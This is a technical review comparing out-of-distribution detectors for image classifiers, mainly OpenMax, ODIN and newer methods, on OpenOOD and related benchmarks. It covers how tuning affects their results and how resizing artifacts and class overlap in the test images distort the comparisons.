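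GradNorm, which beat ODIN on ImageNet in the paper that introduced it, does so again on the far images for ImageNet-1K, with an AUROC of 90.3%. On the near images for CIFAR-10, however, it scores 54.9%, little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues found no detector that led on every benchmark. ASH, which removes most of an image's feature values, is an extreme example, with 95.7% on the far images for ImageNet-1K but only 78.5% on those for CIFAR-10, about 12 points below the softmax score.

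### Single collections behind the averages

The far groups combine very different images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists results for each test collection separately. Its averages for OpenMax and ODIN match OpenOOD's because the paper compares its own detector with methods on OpenOOD's leaderboard. The tables therefore add detail to the earlier results but are not an independent measurement.

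On CIFAR-100, ODIN's lead over the softmax score on far images comes from a single collection, the handwritten digits of MNIST, where it raises the AUROC from 76.1% to 83.8%. On photos of house numbers, it lowers the AUROC from 78.4% to 74.5%. Without MNIST, the far average would be 77.8% for ODIN and 78.3% for the softmax score. The lead has little practical value, because most users of a photo classifier would care more about unfamiliar photos than about white digits on a black background.

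The ImageNet-1K results are more favorable to both methods, which gain on all three far collections. The table shows AUROC before the slash and FPR at 95% TPR after it, both in percent. Under OpenOOD's definition, FPR is the percentage of known images that the detector wrongly flags.

| Unknown images | Softmax score | OpenMax | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 72.1 / 74.5 | 71.4 / 77.3 | 71.7 / 76.8 |
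| NINCO (near) | 80.0 / 56.9 | 78.2 / 60.8 | 77.8 / 68.2 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 88.4 / 43.3 | 92.1 / 25.3 | 91.2 / 36.0 |
| Textures (far) | 82.4 / 60.9 | 88.1 / 40.3 | 89.0 / 49.2 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 84.9 / 50.1 | 87.6 / 37.4 | 88.2 / 46.7 |

SSB-hard has 49,000 photos from 980 classes in a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO is a smaller set that researchers checked by hand. iNaturalist contains photos of plant and animal species, and OpenImage-O is a varied selection from a public photo collection.

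### The measure can change the winner

OpenMax and ODIN have almost the same AUROC on ImageNet-1K, but OpenMax has a clearly lower false positive rate (FPR) on far images. When set to catch 95% of the iNaturalist photos, OpenMax wrongly flags 25% of known images and ODIN flags 36%. Averaged over the three far collections, the rate is 34% for OpenMax, 44% for ODIN and 51% for the softmax score.

ODIN, however, has the highest area under the precision-recall curve when unknown images are the positives, averaging 62.1% over the five collections, compared with 54.1% for the softmax score and 51.8% for OpenMax. Its lead over OpenMax is especially wide on Textures, at 61.0% to 37.5%. This area is larger when the images a detector ranks as most suspicious really are unknown. OpenMax must therefore be ranking a fair number of known images among the most suspicious, even though it raises fewer false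 alarms when catching nearly all the unknown ones.

Someone who can check only a few alarms would therefore have reason to prefer ODIN on this network, while someone who must catch nearly every far image would prefer OpenMax. Precision also depends on the ratio of known to unknown images. The benchmark pairs 45,000 known photos with between a few thousand and 49,000 unknown ones. Unknown images may be much rarer for a classifier in use than in these collected test sets.

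On CIFAR-10, the two measures conflict even more directly. OpenMax has a lower (worse) AUROC than the softmax score on all six collections of unknown images, but also a lower (better) FPR on all of them, averaging 34.3% against 37.2%. Several of these differences are within the variation between training runs, so the evidence is weak in both directions. ODIN is much more clearly worse than the softmax score. Its average FPR is 63.8%, and it does worse by both measures on every collection except MNIST, where it has a higher AUROC and about the same FPR.

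### Altered photos of known classes

In the tests described so far, the known images closely resemble the training images. A deployed classifier also receives blurred photos, drawings and pictures from other sources that still show a known class. OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" tests add such images to the known group. For ImageNet, the added images include artificially damaged photos, pictures of known objects in other styles, and a newly collected set of ordinary photos.

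Guglielmo and Masana report full-spectrum results for all three methods. The table gives the average AUROC over the same five collections of unknown images, before and after the change.

| Detector | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 87.4% → 61.4% | 81.5% → 67.7% |
| OpenMax | 86.2% → 61.1% | 83.5% → 68.0% |
| ODIN | 87.1% → 59.1% | 83.6% → 68.3% |

The advantage that OpenMax and ODIN had over the softmax score on ImageNet-1K nearly disappears. On ImageNet-200, with SSB-hard as the unknown images, the AUROC is 50.9% for the softmax score, 47.6% for OpenMax and 44.3% for ODIN. An AUROC below 50% means that the method tends to rate a known image, altered or not, as more likely to be unknown than a photo of a class the network has never seen.

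The scores show that neither method responds only to new classes. This is useful if the alarm is meant to catch the network's mistakes, such as mislabeling a badly damaged photo of a dog, but it is a failure if the alarm is meant to signal a new kind of object.

### Do better classifiers make better detectors?

In 2018, Neal and colleagues helped establish the open-set practice of splitting the classes of one image collection into known and unknown groups. A common version trains on six classes of CIFAR-10 and treats the other four as unknown. Zhang and colleagues consider these splits good for studying near images but too small to represent realistic problems, because the known and unknown groups both have so few classes. Their own near groups still include one collection from the same source as the known images, but have many more classes.

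OpenMax performs worse than the softmax score on near images in every OpenOOD benchmark, even though it was designed for open-set recognition and might be expected to do best on such images. The subway train that it accepted as a streetcar was an early example of this weakness.

In *Open-Set Recognition: a Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?* (2022), Vaze and colleagues found that networks that label known images more accurately also tend to be better at rejecting unknown classes. They questioned the need for specialised open-set methods, since a well-trained classifier with a simple score from its logits could rival them. The maximum logit's results in OpenOOD fit that conclusion, at least against OpenMax and ODIN.

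Other results don't support a general link between accuracy and detection. In OD-test, ResNet-50 networks classified images more accurately than VGG-16 networks, an older design, but both the softmax score and ODIN detected unknown images better with VGG-16 on average. ODIN was less sensitive than the softmax score to the choice of network. Wang and colleagues found a negative relationship between accuracy and detection on large benchmarks.

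Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the link more carefully by comparing 56 networks that differed only in how they were trained. All were ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, and each was tested with 21 post-hoc detectors, including ODIN but not OpenMax. The unknown images came from eight collections, including OpenOOD's five for ImageNet, pictures of digits and clothes, and artificial test patterns.

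Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then tended to get worse. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level, −0.08 above it, and 0.04 over all the networks, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together and 0 would mean no correlation.

Much of the rise came from adversarially trained networks, which learn from deliberately altered images. Strong alterations reduced both accuracy and detection. A study that includes mostly networks below 76% accuracy will find a positive link between accuracy and detection, but a study of more accurate networks may find no link or a negative one. This can explain part of the disagreement, although the earlier studies also mixed different network designs.

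### Training recipes

Detectors can perform very differently on networks with similar accuracy. The next table gives averages over all 21 detectors and eight collections for some of the networks that Krumpl and colleagues tested. The AUROCs are mostly higher than in OpenOOD because the additional collections include some very easy images.

| Training | Accuracy on known images | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
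| Ordinary (adversarial training at zero strength) | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

AugMix trains the network on blends of altered copies of the same photo. MixUp blends two different photos and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one photo into another. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines several newer techniques to raise accuracy. It produces the most accurate network in the table, but detectors do worst on that network.

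AugMix and MixUp give almost the same accuracy, but their average AUROCs differ by more than five points. Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 squeeze the network's features together and narrow the range of its largest logits, so the scores of known and unknown images overlap more. Detectors that use only the network's outputs, or that depend on particular feature values, degrade most.

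ODIN uses the network's outputs, so these training recipes should make it less reliable. If they make the gap between the largest logit and the others more similar for known and unknown images, a high temperature cannot restore the difference between the two groups. ODIN's pixel changes might still help, but only if known images still have larger gradients than unknown ones.

The effect on OpenMax is harder to predict. Its Weibull distributions are fitted to each network's distances, so shrinking all the logits uniformly would not by itself make the fit worse. But if known and unknown images move closer together relative to the spread of each class, refitting the distributions cannot separate them.

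OpenOOD directly compares changing the training recipe with changing the detector. On ImageNet-1K, training with AugMix raises the softmax score's AUROC from 76.0% to 77.5% on near images and from 85.2% to 86.7% on far ones. Switching from the softmax score to OpenMax or ODIN on the ordinary network raises the far AUROC by about four points but lowers the near AUROC by more than one. AugMix would have been the better choice for someone who can retrain the network and is mainly concerned with near images.

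Krumpl and colleagues also found that the type of unknown image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, more than either the network or the detector did alone. A detector's score on one standard network is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a network with a different recipe. They recommend using detectors based on feature distances or statistics for heavily customized networks, or testing each network separately.

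### Mistakes on known images

*One Model, Many Behaviors* also measured how well the detectors separated unknown images from known photos that the network labelled correctly, and from those it mislabelled. For the softmax score, the AUROC was 90.7% with the correctly labelled photos and 67.7% with the mislabelled ones.

The softmax score is therefore much worse at separating unknown images from hard known ones. It also separated the network's correct labels from its mistakes with an AUROC of 84.8%, so it partly detects likely errors. Across all 21 detectors, the gap between the two groups averaged about ten points and was largest for those that use only the network's outputs.

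This matches the ODIN paper's CIFAR-10 result, in which the photos ODIN rejected included most of the network's mistakes. It also means that a more accurate classifier can improve the measured AUROC without getting better at detecting unfamiliar objects, because it mislabels fewer known photos.

GRAM, a detector that checks patterns of correlation between features in many layers, did not have this problem. Its AUROC was 89.7% with either group, and it could not distinguish correct labels from mistakes. It had the second-best average rank of the 21 detectors across the 56 networks.

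That is surprising because GRAM does badly in OpenOOD, with an AUROC of 61.7% on near images for ImageNet-1K. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation that follows the original method more closely. The two studies also differ in networks and test images, but the contrast shows that common rules are not enough if the code for a method differs. The same caution applies to OpenMax, which has several published versions.

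### A newer kind of network

Most of these comparisons use ResNets, a family of networks from 2015. Guglielmo and Masana also list OpenMax's results on a vision transformer, a newer design that divides a picture into patches and processes them together. When this network is trained on ImageNet-1K, OpenMax has an average AUROC of 83.0%, compared with 81.0% for the softmax score.

The gain again comes from far images, where the average rises from 86.0% to 89.3%. On near images, the two are nearly tied, at 73.6% and 73.5%. OpenMax avoids the loss on near images seen with the ResNet-50, but it is still not good at detecting them.

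The FPR results differ here as well. OpenMax averages 68.8%, worse than the softmax score's 63.8%, whereas on the ResNet-50 OpenMax was better. Its effect varies by dataset, reducing the FPR from 42.4% to 19.6% on iNaturalist but raising it from 56.2% to 73.8% on OpenImage-O.

Other distance-based methods gain more than OpenMax from the change of network. RMDS, for example, compares an image's distance from each class with its distance from the training images as a whole. Its average AUROC is 82.6% on the ResNet-50, slightly below OpenMax's 83.5%, but 87.6% on the vision transformer, well above OpenMax's. Measuring distance from class means is still useful, but OpenMax's way of measuring it, in logit space with a separate tail fit for each class, is no longer the most effective.

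### OpenMax and ODIN beside the detectors of 2026

Several recent detectors adjust the features in the layer before the logits and compute a score from the resulting logits. SCALE multiplies all of an image's features by a factor that depends on how much of their total comes from the largest ones. AdaSCALE also changes the image slightly, as ODIN does, and uses the resulting shift in the features to choose the factor.

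Guglielmo and Masana's method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), sorts an image's features by size. It replaces the largest value with the average largest value across known images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. The method has no settings to tune and needs no unknown images.

The table compares these detectors by average AUROC over all of OpenOOD's test collections for each benchmark, near and far together.

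| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 89.8% | 78.6% | 87.4% | 81.5% |
| OpenMax | 89.0% | 78.5% | 86.2% | 83.5% |
| ODIN | 86.3% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| SCALE | 85.2% | 81.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| AdaSCALE-A | 86.7% | 81.6% | 90.8% | 91.6% |
| RAS | 90.2% | 82.1% | 89.5% | 86.6% |

RAS beats OpenMax and ODIN on all four benchmarks. SCALE and AdaSCALE lead both older methods by about seven and eight points on ImageNet-1K, but OpenMax beats them on CIFAR-10. The RAS figures come from its own authors, who have an interest in the result, though they compared it with rival feature-adjusting methods at their best settings.

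On CIFAR-10, even RAS is less than half a point above the plain softmax score, so the progress since OpenMax and ODIN is mostly on larger problems. Unknown images that resemble the known classes remain difficult on those problems too. On SSB-hard, SCALE's AUROC is 77.2%, about five points above ODIN's and OpenMax's, but SCALE still wrongly flags 68% of known photos when it catches 95% of the unknown ones.

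ODIN is also slow. Guglielmo and Masana timed detectors on 10,000 images with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. ODIN took 89 milliseconds per batch, compared with 18 for a score computed directly from the logits and 20 for RAS. ODIN took almost five times as long as the logit score, more than the factor of three expected from its number of passes through the network.

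## How much the results depended on tuning

ODIN's settings in the original paper were chosen using images much like the test images. In practice, nobody knows beforehand what the unknown images will look like, so the gains reported in the paper could overstate how well ODIN works. The same question applies to OpenMax's settings.

### How the ODIN paper chose its settings

For each collection of unknown images, Liang and colleagues compared ten temperatures, from 1 to 1000, and 21 perturbation sizes, from 0 to 0.004, on 1,000 of its images. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR on those images and tested it on the rest of the collection. Zhang and colleagues describe this as tuning on test samples. The 1,000 images were not in the test, but they had the same source and processing as the test images, so tuning could fit the settings to those traits.

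The rejection threshold does not have this problem, because for any given temperature and perturbation size it depends only on known images.

The table shows the perturbation sizes that Liang and colleagues chose for two of their networks.

| Unknown images | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet (28 layers), CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet (28 layers), CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |
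| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.0024 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0 | 0.0038 | 0 | 0.0038 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 0.0026 |
| iSUN | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | 0.0026 |
| Uniform noise | 0.0014 | 0.0024 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |

For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the perturbation size ranges from 0.0018 to 0.0038. The temperature is 1 for both kinds of noise and 1000 for all the photos. In the other three columns, the temperature is always 1000.

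The most extreme values are for cropped LSUN, where the best perturbation was zero on CIFAR-10 and close to the largest value tried on CIFAR-100. The 40-layer Wide ResNet shows the same pattern. The best value also depended on the training classes. When the 28-layer Wide ResNet learned only 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, the best value for cropped TinyImageNet fell from 0.0026 to 0.0002. A user therefore can't safely reuse a value from a similar network.

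The FPR may be nearly the same over a wide range of settings, so different best values do not prove that tuning matters much. The search also differed slightly from the paper's description. Twenty-one evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.004 are multiples of 0.0002, which excludes the reported values 0.0005 and 0.0011.

### Whether the settings carry over

Liang and colleagues reply that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant". They tuned ODIN on one collection and tested it on the others. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven collections led to the same settings. Tuning on the seventh, cropped LSUN, doubled ODIN's FPR on resized TinyImageNet to 14.9%, which was still well below the softmax score's 40.7%.

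The 28-layer Wide ResNet is a harder test because its best settings varied more. The table gives its FPR when trained on CIFAR-10, and the last column shows the worst result from any of the seven tuning collections.

| Test images | Softmax score | ODIN tuned on the same collection | ODIN tuned on noise | ODIN, worst tuning collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
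| TinyImageNet, resized | 45.6% | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.9% |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.0% | 21.8% | 29.7% | 31.3% |
| LSUN, resized | 35.0% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 25.6% |
| iSUN | 40.6% | 21.3% | 22.8% | 28.9% |

ODIN beat the softmax score in every case. In the worst case it kept 28% to 76% of its improvement, depending on the test images. Tuning on random noise worsened results by no more than about three points on four of the five collections, and anyone can generate noise without knowing what the unknown images will be.

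So for these networks, tuning exaggerated an advantage that ODIN already had. But the evidence is narrower than the paper's conclusion. Both networks in the experiment were trained on CIFAR-10, and there is no such table for CIFAR-100, where noise led to a temperature of 1 for the DenseNet. The photo collections also resemble one another, since most show objects or scenes shrunk to the same size. Cropped LSUN's best settings differed most from the others, and it caused most of the losses.

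Tuning also takes a fair number of images. Liang and colleagues varied the tuning set from 200 to 2,000 images and found that the FPR stabilized above about 1,000.

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) accepts a temperature of 1000 as a reasonable default but finds no principled way to choose the perturbation size, ε, without unknown images. With CIFAR-100 as the known images and photos of house numbers as the unknown ones, the ε that worked best for a network trained on all the data did very badly for one trained on less data, and vice versa. When no unknown images are available, the paper sets ε to zero and uses only the temperature.

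The best settings can also depend on the metric. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) tested ODIN on several ImageNet-trained networks, using difficult photos from other classes. The highest AUROC, 82.2%, came from a ResNet-152 with T = 100 and ε = 0.0024. The lowest FPR, 76.9%, came from a ResNeXt-101 with T = 1000 and no change to the pixels. These are the best results from a search over networks and settings, so they show what ODIN can achieve when both are chosen in hindsight.

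Tuning does not explain all of ODIN's poor results in OpenOOD. For models trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN did worse than the softmax score even at detecting images from TinyImageNet, the source of its tuning images.

### Generalized ODIN

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues tried to remove the need for unknown images. They replaced the fixed temperature with one that the network learns, and they chose the perturbation size using only known images.

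Their starting point is that softmax gives the probability of a class *assuming* that the image is in-distribution. By the rule for conditional probability,

P(class, given in-distribution) = P(class and in-distribution) / P(in-distribution)

Suppose an unfamiliar image has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being an in-distribution cat. Dividing 0.09 by 0.1 gives 90%, so the classifier's confidence is high even though both original numbers are low. Either of those numbers would be more useful to a detector than their ratio.

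The network therefore computes each logit as a quotient:

logit for class i = hᵢ / g

The numerator, hᵢ, measures how well the image's features match class i. The denominator, g, is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same features and uses for every class. Training uses the ordinary loss and only images of known classes. After training, the detector uses the largest h, or sometimes g, as its score instead of the quotient.

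Dividing the h values by g to get the logits has the same effect as using g as the temperature, except that each image has its own g. Suppose a known image has h values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 and a g of 0.1. Its logits are 9, 3 and 2, which give a softmax score of 99.7%. An unknown image has h values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 and a g of 0.05, so its logits are 10, 2 and 0 and its softmax score is 99.96%. The unknown image gets the higher softmax score, so ranking the two images by their largest h would be more accurate.

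Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing forces h and g to behave like the two probabilities. They tried three versions of h and preferred cosine similarity, which compares the direction of the image's features with a learned direction for each class. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, this h had an AUROC of 92% to 94% on six photo collections. The matching g scored between 36% and 54%, where guessing would score 50%, so g did not represent the probability that an image is in-distribution in that network. The split can evidently produce a useful h even when h and g don't match the probabilities that motivated it.

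Hsu and colleagues choose ε by trying six values and keeping the one that gives known validation images the highest total score after the pixel change. A small enough step always raises the score, so this method tends to select the largest step that does not overshoot. The method relies on Liang and colleagues' observation that the scores of known images rise more than those of unknown ones. If this does not hold for some unknown images, the tuning will not reveal it, because it uses only known images.

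The test then reuses the same known images. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that this reuse may overstate results. The effect is probably small here, since the rule sets a single number from six candidates and does not use detection performance.

### Results without unknown images

The new rule for ε also works with ordinary ODIN, so Hsu and colleagues could test ODIN without tuning it on unknown images. They fixed T at 1000. The table gives the AUROC for DenseNets. The column for ODIN tuned on unknown images comes from an earlier paper that used the same network design.

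| Known images | Unknown images | Softmax score | ODIN, tuned on unknown images | ODIN, tuned on known images only | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 91.5% | 98.5% | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 93.9% | 99.2% | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 88.1% | 95.5% | 89.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 76.4% | 85.2% | 91.1% | 98.6% |
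| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 78.2% | 85.5% | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 78.1% | 93.8% | 85.6% | 95.9% |

When tuned without unknown images, ODIN lost six to eight points on CIFAR-10 and fell slightly below the softmax score on two of the three collections. On CIFAR-100, however, it did better without them on two collections, by six points or more. Access to the right tuning images should not make a detector that much worse, so much of the difference probably comes from the networks themselves. This weakens the CIFAR-10 results as evidence that ODIN's gains depended on tuning. ODIN's results also varied a lot between Hsu and colleagues' training runs, with a standard deviation of about four points on resized TinyImageNet for CIFAR-10.

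The comparison also depends on the measure. ODIN tuned only on known CIFAR-10 images had a lower (worse) AUROC than the softmax score on five of six photo collections, but a lower (better) FPR on five of the six.

Generalized ODIN led in every row, but four of the six rows use the resized photos that OpenOOD later dropped because of their artifacts. Hsu and colleagues also ran a more informative test on DomainNet, which shows the same 345 classes as photos, sketches and other kinds of picture. They trained a ResNet-34 on photos of 173 classes and measured the AUROC for several kinds of unfamiliar image.

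| Test images | Softmax score | ODIN, tuned on known images only | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of the other 172 classes | 75.1% | 69.9% | 69.8% |
| Sketches of the known classes | 75.5% | 80.7% | 84.5% |
| Sketches of the other classes | 81.8% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| Quick drawings of the known classes | 78.8% | 96.4% | 96.9% |

Both versions of ODIN detected changes of style well, but did worse than the softmax score when only the classes changed. Removing the need for tuning images did not help ODIN detect unseen classes in ordinary photos.

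Zhang and colleagues' results for Generalized ODIN are similarly mixed. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 89.1% on near images and 95.5% on far ones, at least six points above ODIN's on both. On ImageNet-1K, it was 70.8% and 85.5%, about four points below ODIN's on both and five below the softmax score on near images. The networks' accuracy at labelling known images also fell, from 77.3% to 74.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 76.2% to 74.9% on ImageNet-1K. Generalized ODIN also needs a specially trained network, so it lacks ODIN's main convenience of working with an existing classifier.

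### OpenMax's settings

Bendale and Boult chose OpenMax's settings with a grid search that used a sample of images from unseen classes. They present this as a rough calibration. They say that optimizing a threshold over every possible unknown image "cannot be done experimentally", because no sample can represent them all.

The OpenMax paper got its best results with a tail size of 20, but that value has not proved a good general default. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017), which extends OpenMax with artificially generated unknown images, found that accuracy on unknown classes kept improving up to a tail size of 60 on handwritten digits. On HASYv2, a collection of handwritten symbols, large tails worked badly.

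Bisgin and colleagues tried 96 combinations of settings on three divisions of ImageNet, each with three differently trained networks. The best tail size ranged from 250 to 1,000, and the best α from 2 to 10. They found no clear trend for most settings and concluded that OpenMax needs tuning for every new dataset or application. These tail sizes are not directly comparable with Bendale and Boult's, because this version of OpenMax measures cosine distance in an earlier layer and multiplies it by an adjustable factor.

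But a tail size of 1,000 includes most of a class, since ImageNet has at most about 1,300 training images per class. Extreme value theory does not justify expecting a Weibull distribution over that much of the data, so the fit is just a curve through nearly all the distances. The search also went no higher than 1,000, and that value gave the best result in four of the nine cases, so a larger one might have done better.

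Bisgin and colleagues' design can also show whether tuned settings carry over to new classes. They tuned OpenMax on one group of unknown classes, then tested it on new images of those classes and on unknown classes not used in tuning. The table gives the AUROC for networks with ordinary training.

| Known classes | Unknown classes in the test | Used for tuning? | Softmax score | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
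| Dogs | Other four-legged animals | Yes | 78.1% | 86.6% |
| Dogs | Devices, vehicles, food and others | No | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| Some hunting dogs | Other hunting dogs | Yes | 70.2% | 73.0% |
| Some hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals | No | 77.3% | 75.9% |

OpenMax's lead over the softmax score shrank from more than eight points to four in the first division, and a three-point lead became a small deficit in the second. The new classes look less like the known ones, so the softmax score already does better on them and leaves less room for improvement, which may explain part of the change. But one would expect this pattern if OpenMax's settings partly fit the classes used to choose them.

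Researchers still tune OpenMax case by case. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) searched 140 combinations of settings for each underlying network, and the best α ranged from 1 to 10. With the printed rank weights, an α of 1 turns recalibration off. Either the 2026 code uses different weights, as *OpenNet* does, or the best setting was sometimes no recalibration.

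The stability that Lyu and colleagues report for MetaMax is no evidence to the contrary, since they varied MetaMax's own setting and not OpenMax's.

### Tuning on held-out training classes

A more recent proposal takes the tuning images from the training data. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, treat some of the known classes as if they were unknown:

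1. They pick a few training classes at random and set them aside.
2. They train a new copy of the network on the remaining classes. To this copy, the classes set aside are genuinely unfamiliar.
3. They repeat this with other random choices.
4. They search for the detector settings that best separate the two groups of classes, averaged over all the copies.
5. They repeat the search with different numbers of classes set aside, and keep the number whose settings do best on freshly drawn images.
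6. They apply those settings to the original network, which has learned all the classes.

Most of the computation goes into training extra networks. CIFAR-10 required 50, ten for each number of held-out classes from one to five, with the classes chosen at random each time. ImageNet-1K required 30 extra networks.

Mondal and colleagues tested the procedure on five detectors but not on ODIN or OpenMax. ReAct, ASH and KNN each have one setting to tune. VRA and PLF, which reshape the network's feature values, have three and seven respectively. For comparison, the researchers also tuned each detector on Gaussian noise and on known images with small adversarial changes.

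The procedure helped most when a detector had many settings. For both VRA and PLF, it gave the best AUROC on 10 of 12 tests with CIFAR networks. With CIFAR-10 as the known images and CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones, VRA scored 86.2% with this procedure and 71.8% when tuned on noise. For detectors with a single setting, no tuning method was consistently best. On ImageNet-200, for example, ASH did better on all five collections when tuned on adversarially altered images.

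Mondal and colleagues describe the results as generally comparable to those from OpenOOD's real tuning images. That is true of KNN, but some detectors lost more than three points on far images. On ImageNet-1K, PLF's score rose from 76.8% to 78.1% on near images and fell from 95.3% to 91.9% on far ones. The trade-off makes sense because classes held out from the training data resemble the remaining classes, so tuning on them covers only near images.

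This trade-off would probably be sharper for ODIN. When Liang and colleagues tuned it on the 20 held-out classes of CIFAR-100, the selected settings made it almost identical to the softmax score. For photos from other collections, the same networks did best at a temperature of 1000. Tuning ODIN on held-out classes might therefore leave it little different from the softmax score and remove most of its gains on far images.

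## What was wrong with the test images

Liang and colleagues shrank most of their test photos in the same way, so a detector could do well by responding to traces of the shrinking instead of to what the photos show. Later audits found such traces and also found that many "unseen" images contain classes the network knows.

### Traces of resizing

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, examined the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet photos that Liang and colleagues had released. They found artificial noise in them, which they attribute to a faulty resizing procedure. To show how much the noise gives away, they built a detector that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels and compares the total with the average for training photos:

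smoothness score = |total for this image − average total for training images|

For a strip of four pixels with brightness values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the squared differences between neighboring pixels add up to 0.03. The same values in the order 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.14, so noise raises the total even when the overall brightness stays the same.

Tack and colleagues then rebuilt both sets with a standard resizing function. The new LSUN set has 1,000 photos from each of the ten kinds of scene. The replacement for TinyImageNet has 10,000 photos from a 30-class subset of ImageNet, excluding four classes to avoid overlap with CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC for the original and rebuilt sets, with CIFAR-10 as the known images.

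| Detector | LSUN | TinyImageNet and its replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.7% → 44.1% | 90.5% → 52.8% |
| Softmax score, ordinary training | 90.7% → 87.5% | 88.3% → 87.4% |
| Softmax score, CSI training | 96.3% → 92.1% | 96.2% → 92.4% |
| Rotation prediction, no class labels | 89.2% → 77.7% | 90.5% → 83.2% |

Counting pixel differences worked better than an ordinary classifier's softmax score on the original sets, but no better than guessing on the rebuilt ones. The LSUN comparison better isolates the effect of rebuilding the images, because the rebuilt set shows the same ten kinds of scene, while the replacement for TinyImageNet also changes the classes.

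The real detectors lost far fewer points than the smoothness score. The ordinary softmax score lost one to three, and a detector based on predicting how far an image has been rotated lost seven to twelve. The artifacts therefore helped some methods more than others, which is worse for a comparison than helping them all equally.

These tables don't include ODIN, so its own loss is unknown. Resizing noise cannot explain all of ODIN's reported gains, since they were about as large on cropped TinyImageNet photos, which Liang and colleagues did not shrink. But these small crops often show only part of an object, which also distinguishes them from CIFAR photos. Zhang and colleagues left the resized originals out of OpenOOD v1.5.

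Even correctly processed collections can differ in simple ways. The smoothness score separates photos of house numbers from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 85.9%. For CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 in source and size, the AUROC is only 52.1%. The original ODIN paper also reports an AUROC improvement of less than a point on this pair.

### Known classes among the "unseen" images

A test image counts as unknown if it comes from a different collection than the training images, but the two collections can share classes. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, pointed out that TinyImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also classes in CIFAR-10. For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 of 10,000 TinyImageNet images (about 12%) because they overlapped with CIFAR. They also removed 1,305 images from Places365, a collection of scenes.

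The overlap suggests that part of the low error rate in ODIN's best results came from rejecting photos of CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs and cats, that came from a different source. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN accepted only 7.5% of the resized TinyImageNet photos. If 12% of those photos showed CIFAR-10 classes, ODIN must have rejected more than a third of that 12%, although it rejected only 5% of CIFAR-10's own photos. The true overlap may be smaller, because the 12% figure covers CIFAR in general.

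Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, carried out a similar audit for ImageNet. They looked through 400 random images from each of twelve test sets and counted those that contained an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background. They left out unclear cases.

| Test set | Share containing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
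| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| OpenMax's 360 dropped classes | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Textures, with four overlapping categories removed | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some overlap comes from the labels themselves. Places has a class "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet has "hay". Comparing the lists of labels can catch such cases, but not a plane in a photo labeled "sky" or a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

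These images penalize good classifiers in particular. In one photo of a flying fox, a vision transformer correctly and confidently identified the oranges in the background, but the test counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 labeled the photo a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so the test counted this answer as a correct rejection.

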